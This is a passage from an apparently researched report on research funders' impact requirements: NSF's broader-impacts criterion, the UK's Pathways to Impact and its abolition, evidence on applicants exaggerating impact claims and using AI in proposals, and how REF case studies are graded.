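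*From intent to impact* (Woodson and Boutilier, 2023) compared a representative sample of NSF abstracts with project outcome reports from 2014 to 2017 and found significantly fewer broader impacts in the reports. The decline appeared across NSF's directorates and types of impact, except that benefits to already advantaged groups increased. Because abstracts omit much of what researchers promise, the real shortfall could be larger than measured, although outcome reports may leave things out too. Woodson and Boutilier don't accuse researchers of bad faith, and they doubt that counting impacts captures how good or important each one is.

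### Can reviewers learn to score a statement?

If staff don't know how to assess the criterion, a clearer scoring guide might help. A network of university specialists in broader impacts wrote one, and Iverson, O'Connell and colleagues tested it in *The Reliability and Validity of the ARIS Broader Impacts Rubric*. The rubric divides NSF's five review questions into 16 criteria, such as whether the plan has a timeline and whether its partners' needs are clear. Twenty researchers each used it to score four plans in the last round of tests, in 2024.

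The team checked whether experts considered each criterion relevant, using a ratio that runs from −1 to +1:

ratio = (number who say it is relevant − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

If nine out of ten experts agree, the ratio is 0.8. Twelve of the 16 criteria passed. The four that failed were mostly about originality and evidence. The criterion that a plan be "evidence-based" scored zero because half the researchers thought it relevant and half did not. Some researchers saw evidence and innovation as opposites, a conflict that Congress and NSF had also built into the rules.

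Agreement between scorers was moderate or better on 13 of the 16 criteria. This sounds encouraging, but the figures describe the average of all the scorers, which is much steadier than one person's score. Take the criterion on infrastructure, where the 20 researchers reached a reliability of 0.90. A standard formula converts this to the reliability of a single scorer:

0.90 ÷ (20 − 19 × 0.90) ≈ 0.31

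The same method gives about 0.57 for the average of three scorers and about 0.47 for the average of two, the minimum NSF now requires. Iverson and colleagues treat anything below 0.5 as poor. These numbers are rough because they come from only four plans, but they suggest that a normal NSF panel would have trouble scoring many of the details consistently, even with a good rubric.

The researchers still liked having the rubric. One, who had served on NSF panels, recalled that "no one really knew what was supposed to be in" a broader-impacts statement. Another admitted that they would probably rate a plan higher if they were familiar with the audience, and lower if they weren't and the plan "smelled funny". A shared list of questions can at least make such bias easier to notice. But these were friendly testers, since the 20 who took part were among 87 researchers the rubric's developers had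 recommended.

### A weak rule or weak enforcement?

Supporters of the criterion can reasonably say that NSF never gave it a fair trial. Watts and colleagues report that many scientists welcomed the recognition it gave to outreach, and counts of activities can't measure the value of that recognition. But NSF did little to make researchers carry out the activities they proposed, so someone who quietly dropped a recruitment scheme had little to lose. Until 2013 NSF didn't explicitly require researchers to report the results of these activities, and Nadkarni and Stasch point out that the reviewers of a researcher's next proposal couldn't see the reports on the last one.

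ASTC, an association of science museums and centres, has similarly argued since the Board's report that NSF should treat the two criteria as equals and apply them consistently. It says this would attract and select research with greater public benefit. Its members are natural partners for outreach, so they would gain from the change, but the proposal is worth considering because NSF has not tried it across the agency.

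Better enforcement would probably improve the reports, but it is less clear whether it would produce more benefit. Woodson and Boutilier found the gap in reports filed after the 2013 revision, although many of the projects may have begun earlier. Stricter checks would give applicants a reason to promise only what they were certain to do, such as training their own graduate students, and to avoid the recruitment work that many had failed to report.

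Watts and colleagues favour shared programmes, in which a university runs the outreach and individual researchers join in. Nadkarni and Stasch worry that this would let researchers "off the hook". Shared programmes seem better for recruitment, at least, because they can employ people who know how to recruit and can continue after a three-year grant ends.

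## Why did UK research councils require Pathways to Impact, and why did they drop it?

From 2009, the UK research councils asked applicants for a two-page plan, first called an impact plan and later Pathways to Impact, and an Impact Summary of up to 4,000 characters. According to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*, applicants used the summary to describe who outside academia would benefit and how, and the plan to explain how they would reach those people. The councils abolished both on 1 March 2020, saying that research culture had changed and a separate section was no longer needed. Less than two years earlier, a review for one of the councils had found that the system was working poorly.

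### What applicants had to write

For example, a physicist who wants to build a more sensitive particle detector might write in the summary that makers of hospital scanners could use the design, which might lower patients' radiation doses. In the plan, the physicist would propose a workshop with two manufacturers in the second year, say who would run it, and ask for the money to hold it.

Research Councils UK (RCUK), the councils' joint body, told applicants not to paste the summary into the plan. In *Pathways to Impact* (2016), it also advised them to draft the summary very early, so that it could inform the research design, and to describe academic impact elsewhere in the application. Research excellence remained the "primary criterion". RCUK expected the vast majority of applicants to find some route to impact, but those who saw none could justify this in the plan.

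### The "modest revolt"

While the councils were still phasing in the requirement, Donald Braben of University College London and 18 other scientists called for a boycott. Their letter in Times Higher Education, *Modest revolt to save research from red tape* (February 2009), urged reviewers to ignore the two pages that the requirement added to applications. They wrote that they knew of nobody competent at "foretelling specific future benefits" of research worthy of the name. The signatories included Harry Kroto, a Nobel laureate, and Andre Geim, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2010.

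The signatories also blamed decades of tightening controls for "almost a tenfold decrease" in the rate at which researchers at UK universities won Nobel prizes. They counted 41 science prizes for all UK researchers from 1945 to 1979, and ten from 1980 to 2006. They then excluded seven of the ten because the winners worked at research institutes or in industry, but excluded nobody from the earlier total, so the two totals aren't comparable. Without those exclusions, the rate fell about threefold. Nobel committees also often reward work that is decades old, so some of the later prizes reflect the earlier system.

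Braben raised another objection in *Scientists call for a revolt against grant rule* (Corbyn, 2009). He said that once an applicant named a beneficiary, the councils would insist on delivery and the project would become applied research.

Philip Esler, chief executive of the Arts and Humanities Research Council, replied for all the councils. He said they wanted applicants to point out possible routes to impact, especially through partnerships, so that the councils could support them, and were not asking anyone to predict benefits. He added that applicants who expected no immediate or obvious impact should say so, and that excellent research of that kind "will not be disadvantaged".

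Esler's answer fits the plan better than the summary. The plan takes little foresight, but the summary covers who would benefit from the research and how, which is hard to describe without some kind of forecast.

In November a group of 48, including ten Nobel laureates, asked RCUK to withdraw the policy. Their open letter, *Only scholarly freedom delivers real 'impact' 1* (Times Higher Education, 2009), reported that many more researchers supported the boycott than would say so publicly, because they feared for their careers. The signatories also quoted the Russell Group of leading research universities, which had said in 2007 that nobody had a rigorous way to measure economic impact except in very broad terms.

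In *Impact is created in immeasurable ways 2*, RCUK's chair, Thorpe (2009), repeated that the plans were not forecasts. He also argued that, after a decade of sustained investment, the future of public funding looked much less certain, and researchers had to persuade taxpayers to keep paying.

The critics met RCUK in July 2010 but failed to persuade it to change its policy, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics attack RCUK's 'dogmatic stance' in refusing to rethink impact* (2010). David Willetts, the science minister, agreed that predicting impact was much harder than assessing it afterwards, but declined to ask RCUK to review the policy. RCUK said impact was one of several "secondary criteria" that could settle borderline decisions.

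This is hard to reconcile with Esler's promise. When a council can't afford every excellent proposal, many of its decisions are borderline. A mathematician who honestly said their work had no obvious use could lose to an equally good colleague with a plan, unless the panel gave full credit for a convincing explanation.

### A condition of funding with little force

Research Councils UK (RCUK) later reviewed the scheme and decided to make it stricter. It announced in *RCUK reaffirms its commitment to Pathways to Impact following review* (2015) that an acceptable plan would become a condition of funding for panels meeting after 1 April 2015.

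The condition was weaker in practice than it sounds, because a researcher could succeed on scientific merit and revise the plan afterwards. If a panel at the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) judged a plan unsatisfactory, the council returned it for revision before funding the proposal, according to its newsletter for reviewers (EPSRC, 2020).

The most detailed findings about the scheme come from a review commissioned by the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which funds astronomy, particle physics and nuclear physics. The review covered how the council's researchers planned for impact and how the council assessed, monitored and recorded the results. Its chair, Holliman (2018), reported in *Pathways to excellence in public engagement* that the system was "struggling to consistently deliver" rigorous and properly funded activities.

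Researchers were unsure whether they needed a high-quality plan to win a grant, and it was unclear what made a plan acceptable. Panels preferred to fund what they considered genuine research, so applicants did not ask for impact funds. This made sense for each applicant but weakened the plans, because activities such as school visits take staff time even if nobody budgets for it.

The review team found little evidence that anyone actively managed the plans after the award. Braben had feared that councils would hold researchers to the benefits they named, but hardly anyone at STFC seems to have checked. Researchers were recording more activities than before, but most were one-way communication, such as telling an audience about the research, and researchers didn't measure the results consistently.

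STFC is probably a hard case, because an astronomer can't name users as easily as a medical researcher who already works with a hospital. The review also paid particular attention to public engagement. Holliman thought STFC could fix every problem, and the review made nine recommendations for doing so.

The problems extended beyond STFC. A University of Oxford staff member read more than a hundred plans submitted to several funders in 2019. Almost all promised some public engagement, usually to "inform and inspire" people. Many offered digital resources or visits to schools and festivals, but few requested money or clearly linked the activity, the audience and the research. These were interim impressions in a blog post, without detailed counts, but they fit the description of boilerplate fairly well, since a visit to a science festival could go into nearly any proposal.

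It is less clear whether the plans affected who got funded. No study seems to have tested whether better plans won more grants, and advice within one university was inconsistent. In September 2019 the University of Oxford shared guidance telling applicants that a well-written plan could make the difference between success and rejection. A few months later, the university's blog post *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean* described a perception that plans weren't really part of the decision. Both may have been right, since the biology council scored the plans and NERC did not. The post also reported that about 15% of researchers in Oxford's mathematical, physical and life sciences division were using their plans to request funds for public engagement.

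There is little evidence that good plans led to more impact, either. Fast Track Impact's *10 lessons from grant proposals* (2016) analyses the plans behind some of the top-scoring case studies in the 2014 REF and identifies features they had in common. But because it covers only successful projects, it can't rule out that projects that achieved nothing had equally good plans.

### How the requirement ended

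By 2019 the councils belonged to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), formed the year before. UKRI's executive committee agreed to drop both documents in December 2019. Research Professional News broke the news in January, after an internal memo leaked, and the government confirmed it on 26 January. The change surprised researchers, according to *UKRI*, a post by Laegran, head of knowledge exchange and impact at Edinburgh's research office, and the councils had not yet revised their guidance. UKRI published links to each council's new guidance on 20 February, ten days before the requirement ended.

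UKRI said it wanted to simplify applications. It also said Pathways to Impact had helped change research culture over a decade, and that impact was now a core consideration throughout the application. EPSRC added that a "one size fits all" format had not suited every discipline.

The government gave a different explanation in a statement quoted by Science|Business, promising to remove the requirement to "precisely forecast" the long-term benefits of projects with unpredictable results. The councils had denied since 2009 that they required any such forecast. A columnist in Research Professional News' *The Government wants to make applications easier* did not recognise the description and thought it a bad sign that the government had misrepresented its own policy. When it ended the policy, the government described it much as Braben's group had, although the group had lost its argument with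 RCUK.

Critics thought the plans were dropped because they had become a formality. The Oxford blogger who read the 2019 plans said many researchers regarded them as box-ticking, and a commentator in Research Professional News hoped for a "less tokenistic" replacement.

The evidence only partly supports UKRI's claim about culture. Researchers had learned to write about impact, and at STFC they were recording more of it, but many had not learned to plan it or pay for it. Without the form, researchers who have come to care about impact will go on planning for it, while those who were only filling in the form will probably stop.

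### What replaced it

After UKRI dropped Pathways to Impact, applicants still had to discuss impact, but in the case for support, the main scientific part of the application. Laegran noted that UKRI did not allow extra pages for this, so anything applicants wrote about impact left less room to describe the research.

The councils applied the change differently. EPSRC stopped treating impact as a separate criterion and asked reviewers to consider it as part of the proposal's quality. The Medical Research Council listed social and economic impact under "scientific potential". NERC told applicants to explain how they would help their research have economic and societal impact. But when the University of Oxford blogger checked NERC's guidance for reviewers, it covered scientific impact and hardly anything else, so reviewers had little reason to read those explanations.

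STFC, by contrast, made impact more important after the abolition than before it, at least on paper. By December 2021 impact was a primary criterion for all its grants, and STFC (2021) published descriptions of five levels of quality to help people judge the plans. A public engagement plan at the top level identifies its audience, includes an evaluation and relates directly to the research, while the bottom level is "generic public engagement". STFC also told applicants to ask for the money they needed. These changes address several weaknesses its review had found.

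Elsewhere, researchers kept asking what they should write. UKRI ran a survey from 10 January to 4 February 2022 on how people were handling impact in applications, reviews and panels. It said it did not intend to bring back the old form (UKRI, 2022). One respondent, the British Academy of Management (2022), thought a dedicated section might help, and said applicants were concentrating on short-term impacts because the more important ones would come after the grant ended. UKRI does not appear to have published the results.

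UKRI now uses a common set of questions for most grants, listed in UKRI's *Applicant-led opportunities in the Funding Service*, which it last updated in September 2026. Assessors consider impact in three sections:

- Under "vision", applicants explain how the work "impacts world-leading research, society, the economy or the environment".
- Under "approach", they explain how they will turn outputs into outcomes and impacts.
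- Under "resources and cost justification", they show that their spending will maximise potential outcomes and impacts.

The word "or" in the vision question lets a mathematician answer it by describing benefits to mathematics alone. Applicants are not specifically asked to list users or give a timetable for reaching them, although individual councils can add their own questions. In a separate ethics section, applicants must also say how they will maximise the project's benefits to society and how someone could misuse the research.

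### Did removing the plans make any difference?

No published study appears to have measured the effect of the change. The Oxford blogger intended to compare the 2019 plans with later applications, which could have shown whether researchers became more specific or just wrote less. UKRI designed its survey to cover how people handled impact in applications, not the impacts of the research itself.

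Even without the pandemic, a good comparison would be difficult because researchers now discuss impact in several answers. It would be easier for UKRI to count how many applicants requested money for impact activities before and after March 2020, and how many received it.

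## How far did applicants exaggerate or invent impact?

Some researchers thought they had to predict their impact and exaggerate it, though the UK councils always denied wanting predictions. *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2017) draws on interviews with 50 academics at two research-intensive universities, one in the UK and one in Australia. Many described embellishment as a normal part of applying for money.

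Press coverage went further than the study. Times Higher Education headlined its 2016 article *Academics ‘regularly lie to get research grants’*, and Chubb and Watermeyer later wrote in *Impact sensationalism* that sensationalist headlines had elaborated on their findings.

### How the interviews worked

Jennifer Chubb's doctoral thesis, *Instrumentalism and epistemic responsibility* (2017), describes these interviews, which Reed and Chubb also used, in more detail. It covers 51 academics, 30 in the UK and 21 in Australia. The UK university's research office supplied a list of more than 500 grant applications made since 2009, including unsuccessful ones. Chubb picked about ten names for each research council, aiming for a range of subjects and a fair balance of men and women. Five other UK interviewees held awards for promoting impact, so they may have liked the policy more than most. In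 Australia, the research office drew up the list. Of the 51 academics, 42 had written impact statements and 32 had reviewed them.

Chubb asked interviewees how they understood impact, how they felt about it, what challenges it posed, and what they thought about academic freedom and the duty to communicate research. None of the eight planned questions mentioned exaggeration, so the interviewees seem to have raised it themselves. That makes it more believable that they were familiar with the practice. But because they weren't all asked about it, we can't use the interviews to calculate what percentage of researchers exaggerated. Someone who never mentioned exaggeration may have been honest, discreet, or thinking about something else. Chubb mostly reports that "many" or "several" people held a view, and doesn't claim that the sample represents researchers in either country.

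There are other reasons for caution. Chubb was training staff in research and innovation at the UK university at the time, so some interviewees may have hoped their complaints would reach management. A few clearly wanted to vent, and one banged the desk. Many comments were also about what other people did.

### What the researchers said

A British chemistry professor said, "if I want to do basic science, I have to tell you lies". Another chemist said of such claims, "would I believe it? No, would it help me get the money – yes". An Australian philosopher thought it "virtually impossible" to write an Australian Research Council application without lying. A law professor in Australia said that any academic who had never had to "bullshit or bluff or lie or embellish" would be in trouble with their head of department. Others called the impact statements "charades", "illusions" and "made-up stories".

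These comments came mainly from theoretical fields, such as pure mathematics, basic chemistry, philosophy and literature. A mathematician said their work was several steps away from any problem it might help solve. Researchers in health, engineering and the environment had much less trouble. An Australian engineer said that "research without the impact is not really research". A soil scientist said that industry often paid for applied work and wrote the expected impact into the contract. Some applied researchers sympathised with colleagues in basic science, whose statements they expected to be "fantasy driven" or "bull-dust".

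Some of the pressure may have come from a misunderstanding. Chubb notes that interviewees often assumed funders wanted evidence of actual impact, not just potential impact. Several replied, reasonably, that asking who will benefit and how amounts to asking for a prediction. UK applicants who foresaw no impact could say so instead of lying, but they had no good way to find out whether that answer would lose them the grant.

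Some scientists did not accept the word "lying". An Australian soil scientist thought that pure mathematicians could "spin some yarn" about how their work fitted into a bigger picture, and saw this as imaginative rather than dishonest. A computer scientist said people would "push the boundaries a bit". Another saw the impact plan as separate from the research, and so thought that exaggerating the plan did not make the research less honest. Many scientists may justify the practice to themselves this way, though a funder that pays for both the plan and the research would presumably disagree.

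### Did reviewers catch it?

Aidan Byrne, a former chief executive of the Australian Research Council, gave the most direct reply. Chubb and Watermeyer quote him as saying that a few proposals went too far, but that most were accurate and experts with a "sharp sense of what's plausible and what's implausible" heavily scrutinized them all. An education professor in the study also trusted academic reviewers not to be impressed by flowery claims.

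Byrne had seen how the council handled its proposals, while Chubb and Watermeyer had talked to a few dozen applicants, so the reply deserves some weight. The experience of one British biologist, who was told that their impact statement was "a bit exaggerated", also supports it. But Byrne gave no figures and had an obvious interest in defending the system. Reviewers can recognise an implausible claim, but they can't easily tell when an applicant doesn't believe a plausible one. A British physicist said of the benefits colleagues claimed, "I don't know exactly whether this is true". If reviewers miss most insincere claims, they will catch few even if the practice is common.

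### Four different practices

Much of the argument about lying in impact statements fails to distinguish between four practices, which differ in how bad they are and how well documented they are.

- **Boilerplate:** "This research will be of interest to industry and the wider public." The sentence may even be true.
- **After-the-fact justification:** The theorist chose the problem because it was beautiful, then noticed that it has some bearing on encryption and said so.
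- **Inflation:** The theorist writes that the work will make online banking safer, while privately putting the chance at one in a thousand.
- **Falsehood:** The theorist writes that a bank has agreed to test the results, when nobody has asked a bank.

The evidence is strongest for boilerplate because it is visible in the documents. The ratings of NSF abstracts and the Oxford reading of UK plans both found a good deal of generic text. In Chubb's interviews, a psychologist described writing "nebulous statements" and "going through the motions". Boilerplate of this kind wastes time, but it hardly deceives anyone.

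The evidence for after-the-fact justification comes mostly from researchers' own accounts. An Australian languages professor described adding a section that was "tacked on" to make a project more attractive, and Watermeyer told Times Higher Education that researchers already tended to treat impact statements as an afterthought. A benefit can be real without being the reason for the project, so citing it afterwards isn't dishonest in itself. If the funder wants to know about benefits, the researcher's motives don't matter much. They matter more when the funder takes the statement as evidence of what will guide the work. The languages professor also said that they didn't believe in the connection they had drawn, which makes that case inflation as well.

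There is good evidence that applicants inflated their impact claims, but almost none about how often. Some interviewees also don't quite fit the definition of inflation. Chubb draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who knows the truth and hides it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is. An applicant who has never thought about the uses of a theorem has no private estimate to exaggerate, and writes whatever sounds fundable. Frankfurt considered this worse than lying, but most of the interviewees seemed to think it was better.

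The evidence that applicants lied outright is the weakest, despite the headlines. Researchers who said "lie" were nearly always talking about forecasts. None of the quotations in Chubb's discussion of integrity describes an invented partner, a forged letter of support or a made-up result. As a rough guide to scale, *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding* (Conix, De Peuter and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier estimates of 2 to 4% for outright fraud in research and 34% for questionable practices. Those figures are about research in general, not impact statements, but a similar gap between fraud and questionable practices in grant applications would not be surprising.

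### What the wording of proposals can show

Text analysis can cover far more proposals than interviews can, but it measures tone rather than sincerity. In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) examined 901,717 abstracts of projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1985 and 2020. They looked for adjectives whose frequency had changed, then read examples and kept the adjectives that writers could delete or replace with a neutral word without losing information. Of the 139 "hype" words that remained, such as "groundbreaking", "transformative" and "impactful", 130 became more common. The share of abstracts containing at least one hype word rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020.

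Some of the increases look more dramatic than they are. Use of "sustainable" rose by 25,157%, but the word had appeared only once in 1985. The team also judged each word by how applicants used it in 2020, so it could easily have missed promotional words that had gone out of fashion. A fairer summary is that the promotional words it counted rose from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million words, or roughly one word in every 77.

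Much of this may have little to do with benefits to society. The largest increases were in words for novelty and importance, which scientists also use to praise a method or a gap in the literature. Millar, Batalo and Budgell found in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (2023) that 133 of the same 139 words had also become more common in 2.4 million abstracts of papers from NIH-funded research. They suggest that the habit spreads from applications to papers, but scientists may now write this way everywhere, whether or not a funder asks about impact.

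Because those studies covered only successful applications, they couldn't show whether promotional words help win funding. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) analysed the full text of both funded and rejected proposals: 13,520 to the Novo Nordisk Foundation (a large Danish funder), 2,649 to NIH and 561 to NSF. They counted the same 139 words and adjusted for each applicant's publications, citations and earlier grants. At the Danish foundation, the estimated chance of funding rose from 11% for proposals with the least promotional language to 21% for those with the most. The American proposals, all from one university, showed a similar pattern.

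Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, reported much the same for 11,535 biomedical applications, with the chance of funding at the Danish foundation rising from 14% to 22%. The two studies share most of their authors and appear to share much of their data, so the second is not an independent check on the first. On average, promotional words made up 0.93% of funded NIH proposals and 0.89% of rejected ones, a difference of about three words in a proposal of 8,450. The large effects come from comparing the proposals with the most and least promotional language, and most proposals fall between those extremes.

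Some applicants may call their work "novel" because it is, so these results don't necessarily show that exaggeration helps win funding. Peng and colleagues also scored how unusual each Danish proposal's combination of references was, a common measure of novelty, and found that proposals with more promotional words scored higher. But the novelty score didn't predict funding, so reviewers were not simply rewarding new ideas that happened to be described in promotional language.

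Testing whether wording itself sways readers requires changing the words and keeping everything else the same. Peng and colleagues replaced promotional words in proposals with neutral synonyms, and software then rated most of the proposals as less positive. That is weak evidence about human reviewers. Millar and Budgell tested people in a randomised trial, reported in *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*. They added six promotional phrases to abstracts of medical papers and asked chiropractic students to rate the rigour, the novelty, the researchers' competence and how likely they themselves were to use the findings. By January 2025, 36 students had taken part, and the phrases made no significant difference. The trial is small, and students reading abstracts are not a grant panel, but the result is a reason to doubt that adjectives alone could double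 an applicant's chances.

### Proposals written with AI

Applicants can now produce fluent impact text with almost no effort. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined confidential NSF and NIH proposals from two large American universities with the public abstracts of all awards from 2021 to 2025. They estimated AI use by comparing each abstract with the typical vocabulary of human and AI text. Use rose sharply from 2023, and abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no AI use and one in which AI had altered around 10 to 15% of the sentences. The detector was trained on GPT-3.5 output, so it may miss text from newer models.

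The same researcher's proposals were closer to recently funded work when they showed more AI use. At NIH, they were also about four percentage points more likely to win funding with fairly heavy AI use than with light use, but at NSF there was no significant difference. Qian and colleagues stress that these are correlations. They also had an AI model rewrite abstracts from 2021, which barely changed their distinctiveness, so the similarity seems to be in the ideas and not just the style. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian speculates that reviewers prefer incremental, feasible projects and that AI helps applicants match that preference.

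None of this measures exaggeration, and the study looked at abstracts, not impact statements. A detailed plan used to be some evidence that the applicant had spent time on it, because boilerplate took less effort. An AI model can now name suitable charities, companies and school programmes in seconds, so a statement can be specific without anyone having thought about it. In July 2025 NIH announced that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work. NSF encourages applicants to disclose their use of AI.

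### When does inflation pay?

A simple model helps to explain why honest people might inflate. Let g be the expected funding that an applicant gains by inflating a claim, p the probability that the funder checks it, and L what the applicant loses if the check exposes it. Assume for now that a check always does. Inflation pays when:

g > p × L

Suppose an honest statement gives an applicant a 17% chance of winning $600,000, the average award at the Danish foundation, and an inflated statement gives a 19% chance. The two-point increase is an assumption, but it is modest next to the eight-point difference between the extremes in Qiu and colleagues' data. Inflating the statement adds 2% of $600,000, or $12,000, to the expected award. If a check exposes the inflation and the application is rejected, the applicant loses a 19% chance of $600,000, which is worth $114,000. With a 1% chance of a check,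 the expected loss is $1,140, so inflating is easily worth it. It stops being worthwhile once the chance of a check passes 10.5%.

| Funder's policy | g | L | Inflation pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure sinks the application | $12,000 | $114,000 | 10.5% |
| Same, but impact counts half as much | $6,000 | $108,000 | 5.6% |
| Exposure also rules out the next application | $12,000 | $216,000 | 5.6% |
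| Applicant only has to rewrite the statement | $12,000 | $500 | Always pays |

If a funder checked one proposal in five, inflating impact claims would leave applicants worse off on average under any of the first three policies. If a check exposed only half of the inflated claims, the funder would have to check about twice as many proposals to get the same effect. Under the last policy, even checking every proposal would not be enough. EPSRC's practice was close to the last policy, since a successful applicant with a poor plan only had to revise it. Giving impact less weight also reduces the temptation to exaggerate, but it reduces the reward for a good, honest plan by the same amount.

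When p is close to zero, every applicant has a reason to exaggerate, and reviewers learn to discount what they read. Suppose reviewers mark impact out of ten and assume that everybody has added two points. An applicant whose work deserves a 5 then has to claim a 7 to get a 5, and one who honestly claims a 5 gets a 3. Reviewers can still rank the proposals as long as everyone exaggerates by the same amount. Once most applicants claim a 9 or a 10, reviewers can't, and the sensible response is to ignore the section. One of Chubb's interviewees, a languages lecturer, had nearly reached that point, and sorted applicants into those who ignored the question and "the ones that write something that I don't believe".

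The model may also explain why theorists complained more. A children's health researcher can write a strong statement without exaggerating, so exaggeration adds little. A pure mathematician's honest statement may fall far short of a fundable one. Applicants respond to the g they believe in. Some of the academics told Chubb and Watermeyer that impact didn't decide their reviews, but others said it did, so an applicant could reasonably fear that it would.

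The model leaves out conscience. Many people won't write something they think is untrue for an expected $12,000, and several interviewees who did were plainly unhappy about it. *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices* (2021) argues that competition for project grants encourages and even forces researchers to violate values in their own codes of conduct. "Forces" seems too strong, because many applicants had an honest option. But a funder that relies on conscience alone will give an advantage to the least scrupulous applicants.

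Funders can check some claims much more easily than others. They cannot disprove that a project "may eventually improve cancer treatment", but they can phone a hospital to confirm that it has agreed to take part. This is probably why Chubb heard so much about rosy forecasts and nothing about invented partners. Punishing applicants whose forecasts fail would not help much, because honest forecasts of risky research fail too, and applicants would be safest proposing something dull. Funders would do better to ask for facts they can verify, such as who has agreed to take part and what they will do, and then phone a random sample of these partners before paying.

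## What do the UK's REF case studies show about judging impact afterwards?

Impact claims in the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) are about the past, so assessors can check them, unlike the forecasts in a grant application. Universities submit their publications, a description of their research environment, and impact case studies, which are short accounts, with evidence, of benefits their research helped produce outside academia. The first two rounds were in 2014 and 2021, and the third ends in 2029.

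The case studies have documented many real benefits. They are much less useful for finding out how often research produces benefits, or how much of a benefit would have occurred without the research.

### From old research to a new grade

In an invented example, a civil engineering department has 30 staff. In 2012, two of its researchers found that road salt corrodes the steel inside concrete bridges faster than engineers had assumed. In August 2022, a road agency changed its inspection schedule because of their work, and it now saves £5 million a year on emergency repairs.

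The number of cases a department must submit depends on its size. The REF 2029 impact guidance (2025) requires three from a unit with 20 to 39.99 full-time-equivalent staff. The university should choose the strongest examples, which need not be typical of the department's research. Each case must rest on work that staff did while employed at the university. If both engineers have since moved, only their old university can submit the bridge case.

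In 2014 and 2021, the underlying research also had to be of at least 2* quality, meaning it was internationally recognised for its originality, significance and rigour. The funding bodies have dropped this threshold for 2029 because it was burdensome and excluded valuable local research.

The department then gathers evidence and can list up to ten sources from outside the university, including up to five people the REF team could contact. For the bridges, these might be the agency's old and new schedules, its repair accounts and a letter from its chief engineer. The department then has to describe the case in 2,200 words, most of them about the benefit and how the research led to it.

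A panel of academics and research users grades each case for reach (how widely the benefit spread) and significance (how much difference it made). Grades run from 1* for a modest benefit to 4* for an outstanding one. The panel leaves a case unclassified if it decides the research made no "distinct and material contribution".

Panel members must judge each case study from its text, without following links for more evidence or filling gaps from their own knowledge. They see the supporting sources only if they request an audit, though the REF team also audits a proportion of cases itself. Most grades therefore depend on the university's own account. A university that invents a partner still runs some risk of exposure, whereas applicants for UK grants ran hardly any.

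| | REF 2014 | REF 2021 | REF 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of impact | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| When the benefit had to occur | January 2008 to July 2013 | August 2013 to July 2020, with an optional pandemic extension to December | August 2020 to July 2028 |
| Minimum quality of the research | 2* | 2* | None, if it meets the REF's definition of research |
| Smallest number of cases per unit | 2 | 2 | 1 |

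Impact kept its 25% weight through a pause in the planning of REF 2029, after which the funding bodies changed the other two weights (Coe, *Everything you need to know about REF 2029*). REF 2029 (2026) published the final rules on 11 November 2026, and all four main panels now share the same quality definitions for the first time. The late changes to impact were small. *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Angharad Roberts, 2026) reports that universities get a simpler template and no longer have to flag cases that continue from an earlier round. Universities must submit by noon on 24 November 2028, and the results will help to distribute around £2 billion a year from 2030, according to the final overview by REF 2029 (2025).

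### What one grade is worth

Suppose the panel awards the engineers' three cases 4*, 4* and 3*. Two-thirds of the department's impact is then 4*. If 40% of its publications and 50% of its research environment are also 4*, its overall share is:

(0.55 × 40%) + (0.25 × 67%) + (0.20 × 50%) ≈ 49%

Funding rises more steeply than the star ratings. After the last two exercises, England's funding body gave 4* work four times the weight of 3* work and paid nothing for anything lower. The last column of the table shows the average weight of the three cases on this funding scale. The scale may change after 2029.

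| Grades of the three cases | Impact at 4* | Overall at 4* | Average funding weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4*, 4*, 3* | 67% | 49% | 3.0 |
| 4*, 4*, unclassified | 67% | 49% | 2.7 |
| 4*, 3*, 3* | 33% | 40% | 2.0 |
| 3*, 3*, 3* | 0% | 32% | 1.0 |

If one case study drops from 4* to 3*, the department loses a third of its impact funding. Two outstanding cases and a complete failure earn more than one outstanding case and two very good ones. If a department is small enough to submit only one case, its whole impact score depends on that case.

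The 2014 case studies determined about £1.6 billion of funding over five years, according to King's College London and Digital Science's *The nature, scale and beneficiaries of research impact* (2015). Universities submitted 6,975 of them, so each document of a few pages was worth about £229,000 on average. That gives departments a strong financial reason to spend time on the wording.

### What universities said their research had done

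The King's team used text-mining software to analyse the 6,679 case studies from 2014 that contained no confidential material, and read more than 1,000 cases to support the analysis. The cases varied widely. One described how research on same-day tests for tuberculosis had improved access to care and cut patients' costs in Malawi, Nepal and several other countries. In another, a scholar's work on Virginia Woolf contributed to a novel about Woolf and her sister. Times Higher Education's *REF 2014 impact case studies* (2015) reported that the most common kind of impact was informing government policy.

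The team also counted 3,709 "unique pathways to impact". Each pathway is a link the software made between a field of research and a topic of impact, such as chemistry and clinical guidance. The figure shows that many kinds of research were connected with many kinds of benefit, but it isn't a count of the different ways of getting research used.

The team also could not add up the benefits, because universities reported numbers in different units, over different periods and with different assumptions. It concluded that robust impact metrics were unlikely. A hospital might count patients treated while a theatre counts tickets sold, and both measures might be appropriate. REF 2029 encourages universities to follow standard guidelines for presenting numbers, which should make similar cases easier to compare.

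The King's analysis describes what universities wrote, and the team warned that it probably includes some overstated benefits. The panels had marked some of these down, but the analysis didn't take grades into account. Including them would have added little, since 84% of cases received one of the top two grades.

### Did panels reward the benefit or the writing?

Critics suspect that the REF rewards good storytelling. The best evidence comes from Reichard, Reed and colleagues (2020), who compared high-scoring and low-scoring cases from 2014 in *Writing impact case studies*. The REF doesn't publish grades for individual cases, so they inferred them from departments' overall results, for example where all of a department's cases received 4*. They analysed the language of 124 cases graded 4* and 93 graded 1* or 2*. They also read 85 high-scoring and 90 low-scoring cases for content, many of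 which were in the language sample too.

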